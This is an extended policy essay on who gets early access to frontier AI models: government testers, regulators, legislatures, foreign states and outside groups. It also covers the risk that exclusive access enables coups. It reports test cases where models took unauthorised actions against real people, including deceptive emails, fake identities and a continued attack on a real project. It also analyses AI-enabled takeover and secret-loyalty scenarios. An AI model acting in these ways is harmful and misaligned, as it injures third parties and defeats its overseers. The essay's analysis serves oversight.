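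The centre has few resources for this work. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the centre lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Its position had worsened by November. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent head, and two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. It had also stopped publishing its findings, so regulators elsewhere in government could learn little from its evaluations.

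The UK AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues consider the British government's role more institutionalised than the US government's (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

The institute's testers can learn much that ordinary customers cannot. In cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off important safety filters. According to Nolan, the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

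Private testers have told reporters that they get too little time and computing capacity. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some report having days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Several testers may share one connection with a usage cap, which they reach before they can run a large evaluation. Good tests are also expensive. One company that wanted to test whether models could find and exploit unpublished software flaws would have had to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

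Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short windows and limited connections to the system being voluntary. Testers depend on companies for access, he said, so "you have to stay on their good side". These complaints mostly concern private evaluators. CAISI has more influence because it is part of the government, but it also relies on voluntary agreements, and in May it still had no permanent basis in law.

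Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wants outside testing to start during training. A misaligned model could cause harm at that stage or during the company's own tests, so a review just before release may come too late. With earlier testing, the government would also learn sooner what the developer's staff are about to receive.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised a form of earlier testing. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that third-party evaluators work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

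An embedded evaluator could examine a model on the first day that staff use it, even if the company never plans to release it. But the evaluators would work for outside organisations, not the government. The Associated Press points out that companies can limit such evaluators' access and ignore their findings. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, told the AP that it is unclear what government evaluators are for if companies also hire their own. The White House accord requires companies to hire auditors with a similar task, which CNA describes as monitoring model safety.

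Embedded evaluators could still help in the audit talks if their contract also covered the developer's own use of unreleased models. They could check the access logs and report whether the developer's policy and legal teams use such a model, and how much better it is than the public one at finding loopholes in a draft law. The regulator would then know what kind of adviser the developer was using, though it would not have access to that adviser itself.

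### What testing does for a negotiator

The order comes closest to granting use access in its section on government computer systems, which directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". OpenAI made a similar offer in the spring of 2026. According to Gold, it said it was making its most advanced models available to all vetted levels of government so that they could get ahead of AI-enabled threats.

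The table below compares what each arrangement offers officials. The text of the order is public. The other entries rely on published descriptions.

| Arrangement | What it offers | Policy advice |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release under the order | Up to 30 days with a covered model, with requirements on its use | No mention |
| Cybersecurity tools under the order | Use of covered models to defend computer systems | No mention |
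| CAISI agreements | Testing before and after release, and joint research | No mention |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing before release | No mention |
| OpenAI's offer to governments | Use of its most advanced models, with the stated aim of countering threats | No mention |
| Embedded evaluators | Checks on a company's safety practices by outside organisations | No mention |

None of these arrangements clearly allows an official to ask an unreleased model for advice on an audit rule, though the order does not forbid it. A developer and an agency could agree on broader terms of use, and the unpublished framework might contain some. But the stated purposes all concern safety and security. The White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), likewise describes early access as a way to strengthen cybersecurity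 and promote secure innovation.

Testing narrows the gap in knowledge between governments and developers. Suppose government testers discover that a developer's new model can alter the logs an auditor would inspect. The regulator can then add a clause it would not have thought of without the test, requiring developers to keep a copy of the logs where the model cannot reach it.

The developer's policy team then gives the new clause to the same model and asks how the company could avoid it. The model finds that the clause covers only "commercial systems", so a model used only by staff would be exempt. The regulator's lawyers check the clause with last year's model, which misses the problem. A testing agreement does not improve the adviser the lawyers use, so their model would still find only 10 of the 20 loopholes in the earlier example, compared with 16 for the new model.

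Even what the testers learn may not reach the regulator, because the benchmark is classified and a lawyer who drafts audit rules may lack security clearance. The testers and the lawyers may also work for different agencies.

The tests would be more useful for negotiation if, alongside the hacking tasks, evaluators counted how many planted loopholes the unreleased model finds. If it found 16 out of 20 and the regulator's own model found only 10, the regulator would have a reason to hire more lawyers or ask for more time. Evaluators would need no new kind of access to do this, but they would have to treat strategic advice as an ability worth measuring.

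### When advisory access should start

A government that wanted to close the advice gap would have to negotiate for access to use the developer's model, and the starting date would matter most. For example, Anthropic's staff began using a Mythos-class model 105 days before the public could buy one. Officials who got access 30 days before public release would start 75 days after the staff, so six weeks of audit talks could begin and end before the regulator had access.

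The next table shows other starting dates for a model that staff use for 105 days before release. The last column assumes that the developer gives its staff a new model every 120 days and that officials keep each model until they get the next one.

| Start of officials' access | Days behind the developer's staff | Share of the time with an older model |
|---|---|---|
| When staff start using it | 0 | 0% |
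| 90 days before release | 15 | 12.5% |
| 30 days before release | 75 | 62.5% |
| 14 days before release | 91 | 76% |
| On release | 105 | 87.5% |

The cut in early access from 90 days to 30 matters a great deal for advice. Officials would have an older model than the developer's staff for more than half of the time, rather than about one-eighth of it.

The order's window can open earlier than the table suggests because it counts back from the release to trusted partners, not the public release. Mythos Preview went to partners on 7 April, after 42 days of staff use. A 30-day window would have opened on 8 March, when staff had been using the model for 12 days. If a developer releases a model to everyone at once, there is no partner stage, so the lag would be the full 75 days.

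Neither way of counting works for a model that is only used inside the company. Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, so a window counted back from its release would never open, even if Anthropic's staff used the model for years.

Governments' advisory access should therefore start when a developer deploys a model internally. A workable rule could require the developer to notify the government within a week after anyone outside the teams that build and test a model starts using it for ordinary work. That trigger would be more precise than California's phrase "extensively internally", which the law leaves undefined. Officials would get access at the same time as the developer's policy team, or soon afterwards. The developer would also have to replace the officials' version whenever it gave its own staff a substantially better one, because otherwise the gap could reopen while both sides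 were nominally using the same model.

Early versions are less reliable, and a company may withdraw one if it misbehaves. Officials should then lose access too and go back to the previous model, because the aim is to give them the same access as the developer's staff, including any interruptions.

### Who may use it, and on what terms

The order already allows a broad range of public bodies to get covered models as cybersecurity tools, but it limits how they may use them. Adding "policy analysis and negotiation" to the permitted uses would be a small change to the text, although developers would probably resist it more than the current wording.

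For the audit talks, access could go to about 30 named people, including the drafting lawyers, the negotiators and a few technical experts. This group should work separately from the testers, because a developer may be reluctant to show its model's faults to people who are also negotiating with it. Negotiators also should not have to present their questions as tests.

Unlike testers, negotiators do not need help with hacking or biology. They could therefore use a model with its main filters in place, as long as the developer adjusted those filters so they didn't block ordinary work on a draft rule. This would make advisory access less dangerous than the testing access that developers already grant.

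The negotiators' conversations with the model should stay with the government, and the developer should not be able to read them. The reported framework requires logs of who uses a model, which should help investigators after a leak. An automatic filter could alert a government security officer to possible misuse and tell the developer only that an alert had occurred. Officials should keep the full record so that a court or legislature could later examine how the model influenced a rule.

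The last choice is whether to make access voluntary or compulsory. Under a voluntary system, a developer can help the security agencies but refuse the team writing rules for it, and can withdraw the model during a dispute. A compulsory system would probably need a new statute, for the same reason Just Security gives for licensing. The compulsory duties now under discussion are much narrower. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force will consider whether AI companies should have to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

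As a middle course, the government could use its purchasing contracts to require any company that sells it AI to offer the regulator the same model the company's own policy staff use, at the ordinary price and for a fixed period. Companies could refuse and give up the contract, but many would accept because the government is a large customer. Levi and colleagues already expect companies that stay out of the voluntary framework to be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts.

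A company could also agree not to use unreleased models in its dealings with the regulator. Both teams would have the same adviser without the company having to share an unreleased model, and embedded evaluators could check the logs. The agreement would cost little and avoid most of the security problems of early access. It would be hard to enforce, however, because an employee could ask the internal model about "a company facing a new audit rule" and pass on the answer informally. The regulator would also lose any benefit that the stronger model might have brought to both sides.

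### Objections

Developers and security officials would worry about leaks. More users and more computers give thieves more ways to steal a model, and governments are attractive targets. If 1,000 employees already use the model, 30 officials would add only 3% more users, but they may work on less secure computers. The order and the reported framework address the risk of leaks with secure storage, access logs and rules on insider risk.

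Government hosting would keep the regulator's questions from the company, but it would create a second copy of the weights that thieves could steal. WilmerHale expects the handling of weights and trade secrets to need careful negotiation. According to Edwards, CAISI has been working with the non-profit OpenMined since March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If those methods also worked for everyday use, it might be possible to protect both the questions and the weights. Until then, the risk of using the developer's computers under a strict contract seems acceptable for work on an audit rule, but a negotiation about military secrets would call for government hosting.

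Advisory access need not expose many industrial secrets, because officials would see the model's answers but not its weights, code or training methods. The developer would have to remove anything the model had learned from confidential company files, which would also prevent a regulator from using the model to find out the lowest terms the company would accept. Officials could still learn how capable the model is, and one of them might later join a competitor. Nondisclosure agreements and limits on the number of questions would reduce, but not eliminate, the value of what they could take with them.

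Delay is a more serious problem for testing than for advice. Levi and colleagues warn customers that a review of up to 30 days may push back release dates. Whether it does depends on how long the company uses the model internally before release. A developer that uses a model internally for 105 days can fit in a 30-day review without moving the release, but one that wants to sell a model after two weeks cannot. Advisory access need not delay a release, because the product can go on sale while the regulator is still asking questions.

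The regulator might also become dependent on the developer's goodwill. Chan's remark about testers would apply to negotiators too. An official who expects to receive the next model in three months has a reason not to offend the company that supplies it. Free access is especially risky because the company can present it as a favour and withdraw it at will. Paying the ordinary price under a fixed-term contract would help, as would a clause that keeps the current model available until the talks end, even if the company objects to the regulator's position.

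Favouritism is the hardest objection to answer under the present system, because the government helps choose the trusted partners and has published no criteria. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this power against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the Republican National Committee gets an unreleased model before an election while the Democratic National Committee has to wait. Nobody has reported a case like this, and the White House says it is not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

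Only a handful of companies attended the briefing where officials discussed the framework, according to Nolan, and smaller developers that were left out fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework.

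Publishing the criteria would be a good start, because companies and legislators cannot challenge criteria they have never seen. The government could then define eligible users by category, such as every agency with legal authority over AI, and give written reasons when it rejects an applicant. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and court review when an administration restricts a model, and the same rules could apply to decisions about early access. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight in a civilian agency, where the public could see and question it. Some details of the benchmark could stay secret for security reasons, but those reasons do not justify withholding the list of public bodies allowed to ask a model for advice.

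## The danger of exclusive access for one executive or one country

If only the executive branch gets early access, it may catch up with the developer but also move ahead of the institutions that are supposed to restrain it. The team drafting the audit rule would get better advice, but so would a president who wanted to ignore a court ruling, while judges, legislators and opposition parties still used last year's models. A similar problem arises between countries if one government decides when all the others can use a model.

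### How exclusive access could help someone seize power

Exclusive access means that only one person, company or part of government can use a much stronger model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) treat it in the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* as one of three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group take control of a state, even an established democracy. They consider it dangerous whether the holder runs a company or a country. A chief executive or head of state could demand sole use of the newest model for reasons that sound sensible, such as security or productivity.

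The argument is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategic planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues described such AI as far beyond existing systems, though many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five to ten years. Someone with exclusive access to it might develop new weapons or hack military robots. It could also help with older methods of taking power by developing political strategy and propaganda and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

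Suppose a president with one year left in office wants to stay longer. The president's adviser could search the constitution, emergency laws and past rulings for provisions that are unclear or slow to enforce. It could compare sequences of moves, such as replacing the head of the election authority before or after declaring an emergency. It could predict how each judge, general and party leader would respond, and revise the plan after every move. An adviser in the audit talks would do much the same work for a harmless purpose.

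A president could already ask lawyers, pollsters and strategists for this help, but any of them might refuse, resign or call a journalist. Suppose the planning takes 20 people, and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If an AI adviser does most of the planning and only three people need to know, the chance rises to 0.9^3, or about 73%. The difference could be smaller, because staff influence one another and a president would choose loyal ones. The calculation covers only the planning, and carrying out the plan would still take many people.

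The chief executive of an AI company controls the model, its safeguards and the records of its use. An AI adviser could help the executive find gaps in an inspector's powers or predict which officials would side with the company. But the executive has no army and cannot issue legal orders, so taking over a state would also require armed force or allies who had it.

The table below compares exclusive access with the report's other two risk factors.

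| Risk factor | How it could help someone seize power | Must institutions such as the army already rely on the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | AI systems that obey one leader replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order | Yes |
| Secret loyalty | AI systems that appear to serve the law covertly serve one person or group | Yes |
| Exclusive access | One person or group can plan, persuade, design weapons or hack far better than anyone else | No |

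Exclusive access can make both kinds of loyalty more dangerous. A head of state could ask the adviser how to bring obedient AI into the army, and a chief executive could use a superior model to hide a loyalty that outsiders' tools cannot detect. But even a model with no special loyalty to anyone, which would pass an audit for hidden loyalties, would give its only user an advantage over opponents who have nothing comparable.

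### Replies after the limited release of Mythos

The argument got its first real example in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, an essay written soon afterwards, suggests that the model's hacking ability reduces the number of people needed to cause disruption at a critical moment. In the essay's scenario, a small group gets early access, finds weaknesses in politically important computer systems, and attacks them during a disputed election or a succession crisis. The group then uses its existing government connections to claim authority while others are still struggling to respond.

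The essay presents this path as more likely in the near term than the report's more dramatic scenarios. It needs no robot army, for instance. But Mythos makes only the early steps easier. The group would still have to persuade officials and security forces to accept its authority, and finding software flaws would not help much with that.

The essay presents Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing the model with defenders, as a useful precedent for letting defenders repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. But it objects that a private company decided, by its own criteria, whose systems were important enough to protect. That would give people plotting to take power a reason to pressure or infiltrate the company.

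Glasswing also exposes two gaps in the 2025 report. The report gives no clear way to distinguish a responsible limited release from the start of dangerous exclusive access, which can look the same from outside. It would help to know how many independent organisations have the model, whether the criteria for choosing them are public, and when the restriction ends. The report's safeguards also depend on having time to prepare. Davidson and colleagues wanted them in place before AI could meaningfully help with a coup, but Anthropic had to choose its partners before any outside body had rules for such a choice.

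One commenter on the essay thought the end date mattered most. The commenter argued that the longer a company keeps a powerful model to itself, the more others will want to control it. The situation can end in three ways: someone who holds or wants power takes control of the company, the company seeks power itself, or the model stops being unique because it is released or a competitor matches it. The commenter compared this with Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws and normally gives suppliers 90 days before it publishes them. A counterargument is that Glasswing's partners were repairing flaws throughout the restriction, which should make the model less valuable to an attacker over time.

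### How large and how long a lead would have to be

The leads of 2026 were too small and too widely shared to fit the report's worst cases. Anthropic had Mythos Preview to itself for 42 days, but its staff used the model, not just one executive. Its later Model 2 was only a modest improvement on Mythos 5. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late November, Dario Amodei described the leading US companies as often only a few months apart, with Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind.

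There is also no good evidence that a lead of a few months makes anyone much better at political strategy. In the bargaining experiments, stronger models got better prices, but a plan to take power would be far more complicated than a sale. Even in those experiments, models often failed to use what they knew about their opponents.

The same lead could matter much more if AI progress accelerates. In the forecast Nardo used, a three-month lag becomes a twentyfold disadvantage by May 2029. Davidson and colleagues expected advanced systems to do at least a month of thinking in a day. At that speed, a system could do almost nine years of thinking in the 105 days between staff use and public release in the Mythos case. Officials, soldiers and voters would still act at human speed, so nobody could use all of that thinking in that time.

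Courts can stop an unlawful plan, but they may rule too late. After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the court in California took 177 days to set aside one designation and the D.C. Circuit took 206 days to uphold the other, both longer than the 105-day lead. Judges can suspend a government action much sooner, though the D.C. Circuit declined to do so in April. An adviser could exploit these delays by recommending actions that are hard to reverse, even if the government expects to lose the case. Courts also rely on officials to obey their orders.

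Armies are a stronger check on a sudden takeover as long as people serve in them. An AI adviser can predict which general will object and suggest a replacement, but it can't make the soldiers obey the replacement. Even so, Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The check would largely disappear if machines loyal to one leader replaced the soldiers.

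Voters can remove a government at the next election, and can protest or strike before then. These checks work less well if the government has already changed the election rules or disqualified its main opponent. Exclusive access to strategic advice therefore seems more likely, on its own, to speed up a gradual weakening of democracy than to produce a sudden coup. Each step might be legal, or close enough to legal that a court would need months to rule on it, and perhaps no single step would alarm enough people to provoke resistance.

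### Sharing access among several bodies

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their models' capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access to them. They also want governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Any body that gets an adviser for this purpose should get the same model as the executive, at the same time. It would also need its own safeguards against misuse.

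A legislature could use an adviser to check what a government bill would allow. If the president asked for emergency powers, the adviser could list every power that would outlast the emergency and draft amendments that set end dates for those powers. It could also compare the president's orders with the laws they cite. The main danger is that the majority party would control the adviser and use it to help a president from the same party. A nonpartisan research service could give both sides equal access and keep each side's questions secret from the other.

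A court could use an AI adviser to organise a long record, find relevant precedents or test a technical claim. In the Pentagon case, for example, judges had to consider whether Anthropic could alter Claude after delivering it. But if a judge consults a model in private, the parties cannot challenge its output. The model may also cite a precedent that does not exist, and if its maker is involved in the case, it may be biased toward that company. It would be safer for a court-appointed expert to use a model from another supplier and give both parties all the questions and answers. Courts cannot act until someone brings a case, so an adviser for judges would be of little use if nobody else noticed the problem.

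A national audit office could check for exclusive access by examining which officials used the strongest models, for what purposes and for how long, and comparing this with what the government had told the legislature. It could use an AI adviser to search millions of log entries for unusual patterns, such as one office working on election law late at night. The auditors would need a legal right to see complete logs, which matter more for this task than having the newest model. The audit office would become a tempting target for thieves because its files would cover many agencies. An adviser that raised too many false alarms could also waste the auditors' time or unfairly damage an official's reputation.

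An opposition party would have the strongest motive to look for abuses by the government. It could use an AI adviser to predict the government's next moves, prepare a legal challenge and identify other parties that might join a protest. It could also use the adviser to manipulate voters, or to plan its own abuse of power after winning an election. If the government chose which parties got access, it would be tempted to exclude the critics who threatened it most. A published rule, such as access for every party with at least 5% of the seats in the legislature, would be fairer. The governing party should get its adviser on the same terms, and officials should not use the government's adviser for campaigning.

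The four bodies would not be independent checks if one company or official could switch off all their advisers at once, so they should have at least two suppliers between them. The law should also require a court order before anyone suspends access during a dispute with the executive. These protections would have to be in place before a crisis. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they think some would be hard for one person to remove and others might prevent the opportunity from arising.

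### Sharing advice without sharing the weights

Giving the legislature, court, auditor and opposition party their own copies of the model would increase the risk of theft. Suppose each copy, including the developer's, has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year. Adding the other four would raise the chance of at least one theft from 2% to 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. The real increase could be larger, because a political party's computers would probably be easier to break into than the developer's. Even developers have trouble securing their systems. According to Mathur, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues by the end of November.

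All four bodies can get advice without having the weights, by sending questions to a model on well-protected computers and receiving only its answers. Thieves who break into a legislator's account might read some conversations or use the model until someone notices, but they could not copy the model and run it elsewhere without safeguards. The host can also keep the main filters in place, as it could for negotiators. Limits on the number of questions would make it harder to train a copy from the answers.

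RUSI recommends applying established information security principles to access, including giving users only what they need and only for a limited time. For these four bodies, that could mean separate accounts for named users, no connection to outside systems, and a review every few months. An independent supervisor, not the executive, should receive any automatic alerts about misuse.

Supervised use leaves two risks. Users can still misuse advice that passes the filters, especially advice on propaganda or election strategy, and whoever runs the computers can cut off access. An independent host or a second supplier would reduce the second risk. With these arrangements, the added danger of theft or misuse seems small enough to justify sharing a strong general adviser. That reasoning would not justify giving a party or a court the weights of a model built to find software flaws. General release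 would also end exclusive access, but it would give attackers the model too.

### US testers before British ones

On 24 September 2026, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them (as relayed in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the same office took part in the June request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6.

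A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies." A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to US organisations only, and that the British institute missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the British had not lost all early access.

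The US government soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give the institute early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (LBC, *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). Narayan confirmed the next day that pre-release testing would continue. When asked if the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

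Even Britain regained only evaluation access, 17 days after Politico's report, and few countries have as much to offer in return. Britain's institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and its work is useful to American companies. For example, its joint review with Anthropic in October found that Mythos 5 had continued an attack on a real software project during a test, even when told that its target was a real person and that the attack could cause harm (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). A small state with no comparable testers would have less influence in Washington.

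### Limits on foreign users and Europe's access to Mythos

European organisations had been trying to get Mythos since its limited release in April. On 2 June, Anthropic announced it was widening access, which RUSI describes as partly an attempt to make amends with them. President Trump signed his order on early government access the same day, and the ban on foreign nationals followed ten days later.

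European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian, France, that month, but they didn't discuss the ban. RUSI reports no firm result from the meeting beyond remarks on collaboration and regulation. Meanwhile, the White House and Anthropic were working on their own framework for judging how serious a model's flaws are. Their negotiation affected the Europeans, who had almost no part in it.

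The government lifted the restrictions by 30 June, according to Kumari. Fable 5 could go back on general sale, but Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved US organisations. When Mythos 5.1 followed in September, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include international partners as quickly as possible. European organisations that wanted the strongest version needed Anthropic to choose them and the US government to agree.

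The EU's AI Office can demand access to a company's model to evaluate it, but a US order could forbid the company to supply the model to any foreign national. The company would then face contradictory legal demands.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

In a RUSI commentary, Louise Marie Hurel argues that governments increasingly treat access to frontier AI as a matter of national security, which leaves decisions about it to a few people, with little public debate. She expects this to lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

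Fragmentation means that every company and government sets its own levels of access, so a label such as "trusted partner" has no fixed meaning. Hurel accepts that some models need tighter control than others, but she objects that outsiders often cannot see the criteria or appeal a decision. She also asks whether 30 days of early US access is the minimum needed for a security review or just the period the parties could agree on. Each extra day of exclusive American use could also delay other countries' access.

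Exclusion pushes other countries to build their own models or use open-weight ones. The European Commission has proposed measures to strengthen European computing infrastructure, and a group of companies including BAE Systems plans a British frontier model. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Latin American countries have launched Latam-GPT. Hurel doubts that such projects can make countries fully independent, but expects US restrictions to make Chinese models more attractive.

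Switching to a Chinese model may mean a moderate loss of capability. At Epoch's average rate of progress, a lag of six to 12 months equals about 7.5 to 15 points on its capabilities index. Individual models can do better than this range suggests. Constantin reported that in July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. A government that switched would depend less on Washington, but it would need to check the model for biases and hidden changes.

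Hurel uses "capture" to mean that a government can control what AI companies offer, the reverse of regulatory capture. Companies that negotiate with Washington one at a time are easier to pressure, particularly after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. They also have a commercial reason to cooperate, since being a trusted partner could help them win government contracts. Hurel thinks a shared, published standard would make it easier for companies to resist. It would also help foreign customers, who have little reason to rely on a company's promise of access if officials can privately persuade it to withdraw the model.

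Whoever controls access can also gain bargaining power in unrelated disputes. Suppose a small country is negotiating a digital tax with the United States, and its finance ministry relies on an American AI adviser. If Washington could cut off the adviser when talks failed, the country would lose more from a breakdown and could expect a worse settlement, even if Washington never cut off access.

Poorer states could face a more basic danger, an AI-enabled takeover. Some commenters on the essay about Mythos expected the first takeovers to happen in countries with weak governments, a few critical computer systems or poor civilian control of the army. One added that these governments would have no relationship with the frontier companies. The commenters cited no cases, but a government without that relationship would struggle to join a programme like Glasswing or to get a restriction lifted.

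Several small states could buy access together, which would give them more influence than each has alone. Their contract could guarantee a model for a fixed period and require several months' notice before the supplier withdrew it, though a US order might override both terms. They could also keep an open-weight model running on their own computers, so that their officials would still have an adviser, though a weaker one, if Washington cut off the American model during negotiations.

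## Advisers for civil society, legislatures and the public

A small state can ask Washington to restore its access, but a tenants' union or a junior legislator who wants to improve the audit rule has no such channel and little to offer a developer in exchange for access. Developers could help by giving selected outside groups the models their own staff use, or by releasing their models to everyone sooner. A public body could also run a strong adviser for every group that meets published criteria. Groups without any of this help can still use open-weight models, which trail the best commercial ones by several months.

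### Model access parity

Outside researchers had trouble getting enough access to models well before Mythos. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, described how closed releases make it hard to give outsiders enough access for important safety research. Their concern was access for studying models. Nardo's essay *Model access for third parties* goes further and proposes that selected outside groups should be able to use models about as strong as those a developer's staff use. Nardo calls this model access parity.

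The essay gives three reasons to make parity a priority. First, outside groups could direct billions of dollars of AI labour at problems they consider important. Second, the staff's advantage could grow from 2x to 60x if AI progress accelerates, so parity might be worth more than having ten times as many people in outside groups. Third, outsiders were still fairly close to parity in the summer of 2026, and Nardo expected early precedents to last. The second reason is the weakest for policy work, because its pace also depends on ministers and meetings.

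One commenter added that most safety work will probably happen outside whichever company is ahead when it matters most. Someone who works on safety at OpenAI or Anthropic today could easily be an outsider by then if a competitor has taken the lead. Even the leading company might restrict its best model to a small, secret group of employees. The commenter thought the extra danger from outside users would be manageable if they were far fewer than employees, perhaps a fifth as many.

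Nardo lists the kinds of groups that might qualify, and intends the list to be broad:

| Type of group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Evaluators and forecasters | METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI |
| Outside safety researchers | Redwood Research, FAR.ai, university laboratories |
| Grantmakers | Coefficient Giving, Longview |
| Groups that study the long-term future | Forethought |
| Builders of tools and defences | Teams working on better reasoning, coordination, computer security and biosecurity |
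| Possibly some government bodies | The EU AI Office, CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute |

Nardo says three to five of these organisations might provide most of the benefit. The LessWrong page *Third party model access* still lists which should come first as an open question.

Almost all the named groups work on AI safety or fund it, and none is a trade union, consumer organisation, newspaper or parliament. If developers gave only these groups access equal to their own, a think tank that studies AI risk would have a much better adviser than a civil rights group commenting on the same audit rule. Nardo deliberately leaves out the general public, arguing that public access raises different strategic questions, but expects that things would probably go better if the public had similar access too.

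It is also unclear how a group could qualify for equal access. One commenter recalls that in 2023, outsiders could get the base version of GPT-4 (the model before it was trained as an assistant) by sending OpenAI a Slack message. Few did, because it was much less useful than the finished product. By 2026, an outside group might need government approval as well as a friendly contact.

One reader, whose team was negotiating for computing power, asked whether to get a security certificate or avoid European data centres. Nardo replied that senior company employees liked the idea of improving security in advance, but Nardo doubted that it would work, because the obstacle keeps changing. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners for the importance of their software. In a post that a commenter quotes in the same discussion, the company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more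 than 100 million people. Perfect security would not have got a research group onto that list, and a few weeks later the obstacle was nationality. Nardo's working title for a follow-up essay was "I can't think of good interventions for ensuring third-party model access".

### Whether evaluators should disclose their access

METR did not discuss most of its access, so other commenters asked whether its agreements with companies prevented it from speaking. A METR employee did not remember the exact policy, but guessed that METR would first complain privately about an unreleased model and go public when the model came out. It would also tell the government if poor access left it unable to rule out an imminent existential risk. The employee also said that METR is not very adversarial towards companies day to day.

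Nardo argued that as long as outsiders depend entirely on the companies' goodwill, keeping quiet is justified because it spares the companies requests from other groups. A critic replied that safety groups were making the companies' arguments for them, since a company can easily ignore a request. The critic had more sympathy for secrecy about hacking or biology, but this dispute was about filters on AI research in a model already on sale. When asked, Apollo Research said it had no version of the model without those filters.

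The critic has the better argument for models that are already public. If groups answer only when they have no special access, people can infer from a group's silence that it has such access, so silence won't protect anyone for long. A common rule would work better, under which every group with special access publishes a short statement of which model it has, which filters are off, what it may use the model for and when the access ends.

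Disclosure matters even more for use access. Suppose a developer that wants yearly audits gives a think tank free access to an unreleased model, and the think tank uses the model to write a paper supporting such audits. Readers should know this for the same reason they should know who funded the paper.

### A public-interest advisory deployment

Equal access depends on each group's relations with each company. A public-interest advisory deployment would instead provide a strong model to every qualifying group on the same published terms. The table below specifies such a deployment that a legislature could set up.

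| Question | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Who hosts it? | An independent trust holds the accounts and contracts. The weights stay on a cloud provider's secure computers. |
| Who qualifies? | Legislators' offices, parliamentary research services, regulators, registered charities, unions, university researchers and small states. Groups that get more than a tenth of their income from AI developers do not. |
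| Which version does it run? | The newest model that the developer's own policy staff use, with its main filters on. Users can keep one version until their consultation or negotiation ends. |
| Who pays? | The legislature, through a five-year grant. Groups pay nothing up to a monthly limit. |
| Who can read the questions? | Only the group that asked. If a filter detects possible misuse, a security officer at the trust can read that exchange, but the developer and the government cannot. |
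| Who handles complaints? | An ombudsman who can overturn the trust's decisions, and who rules on blocked work within two working days. |

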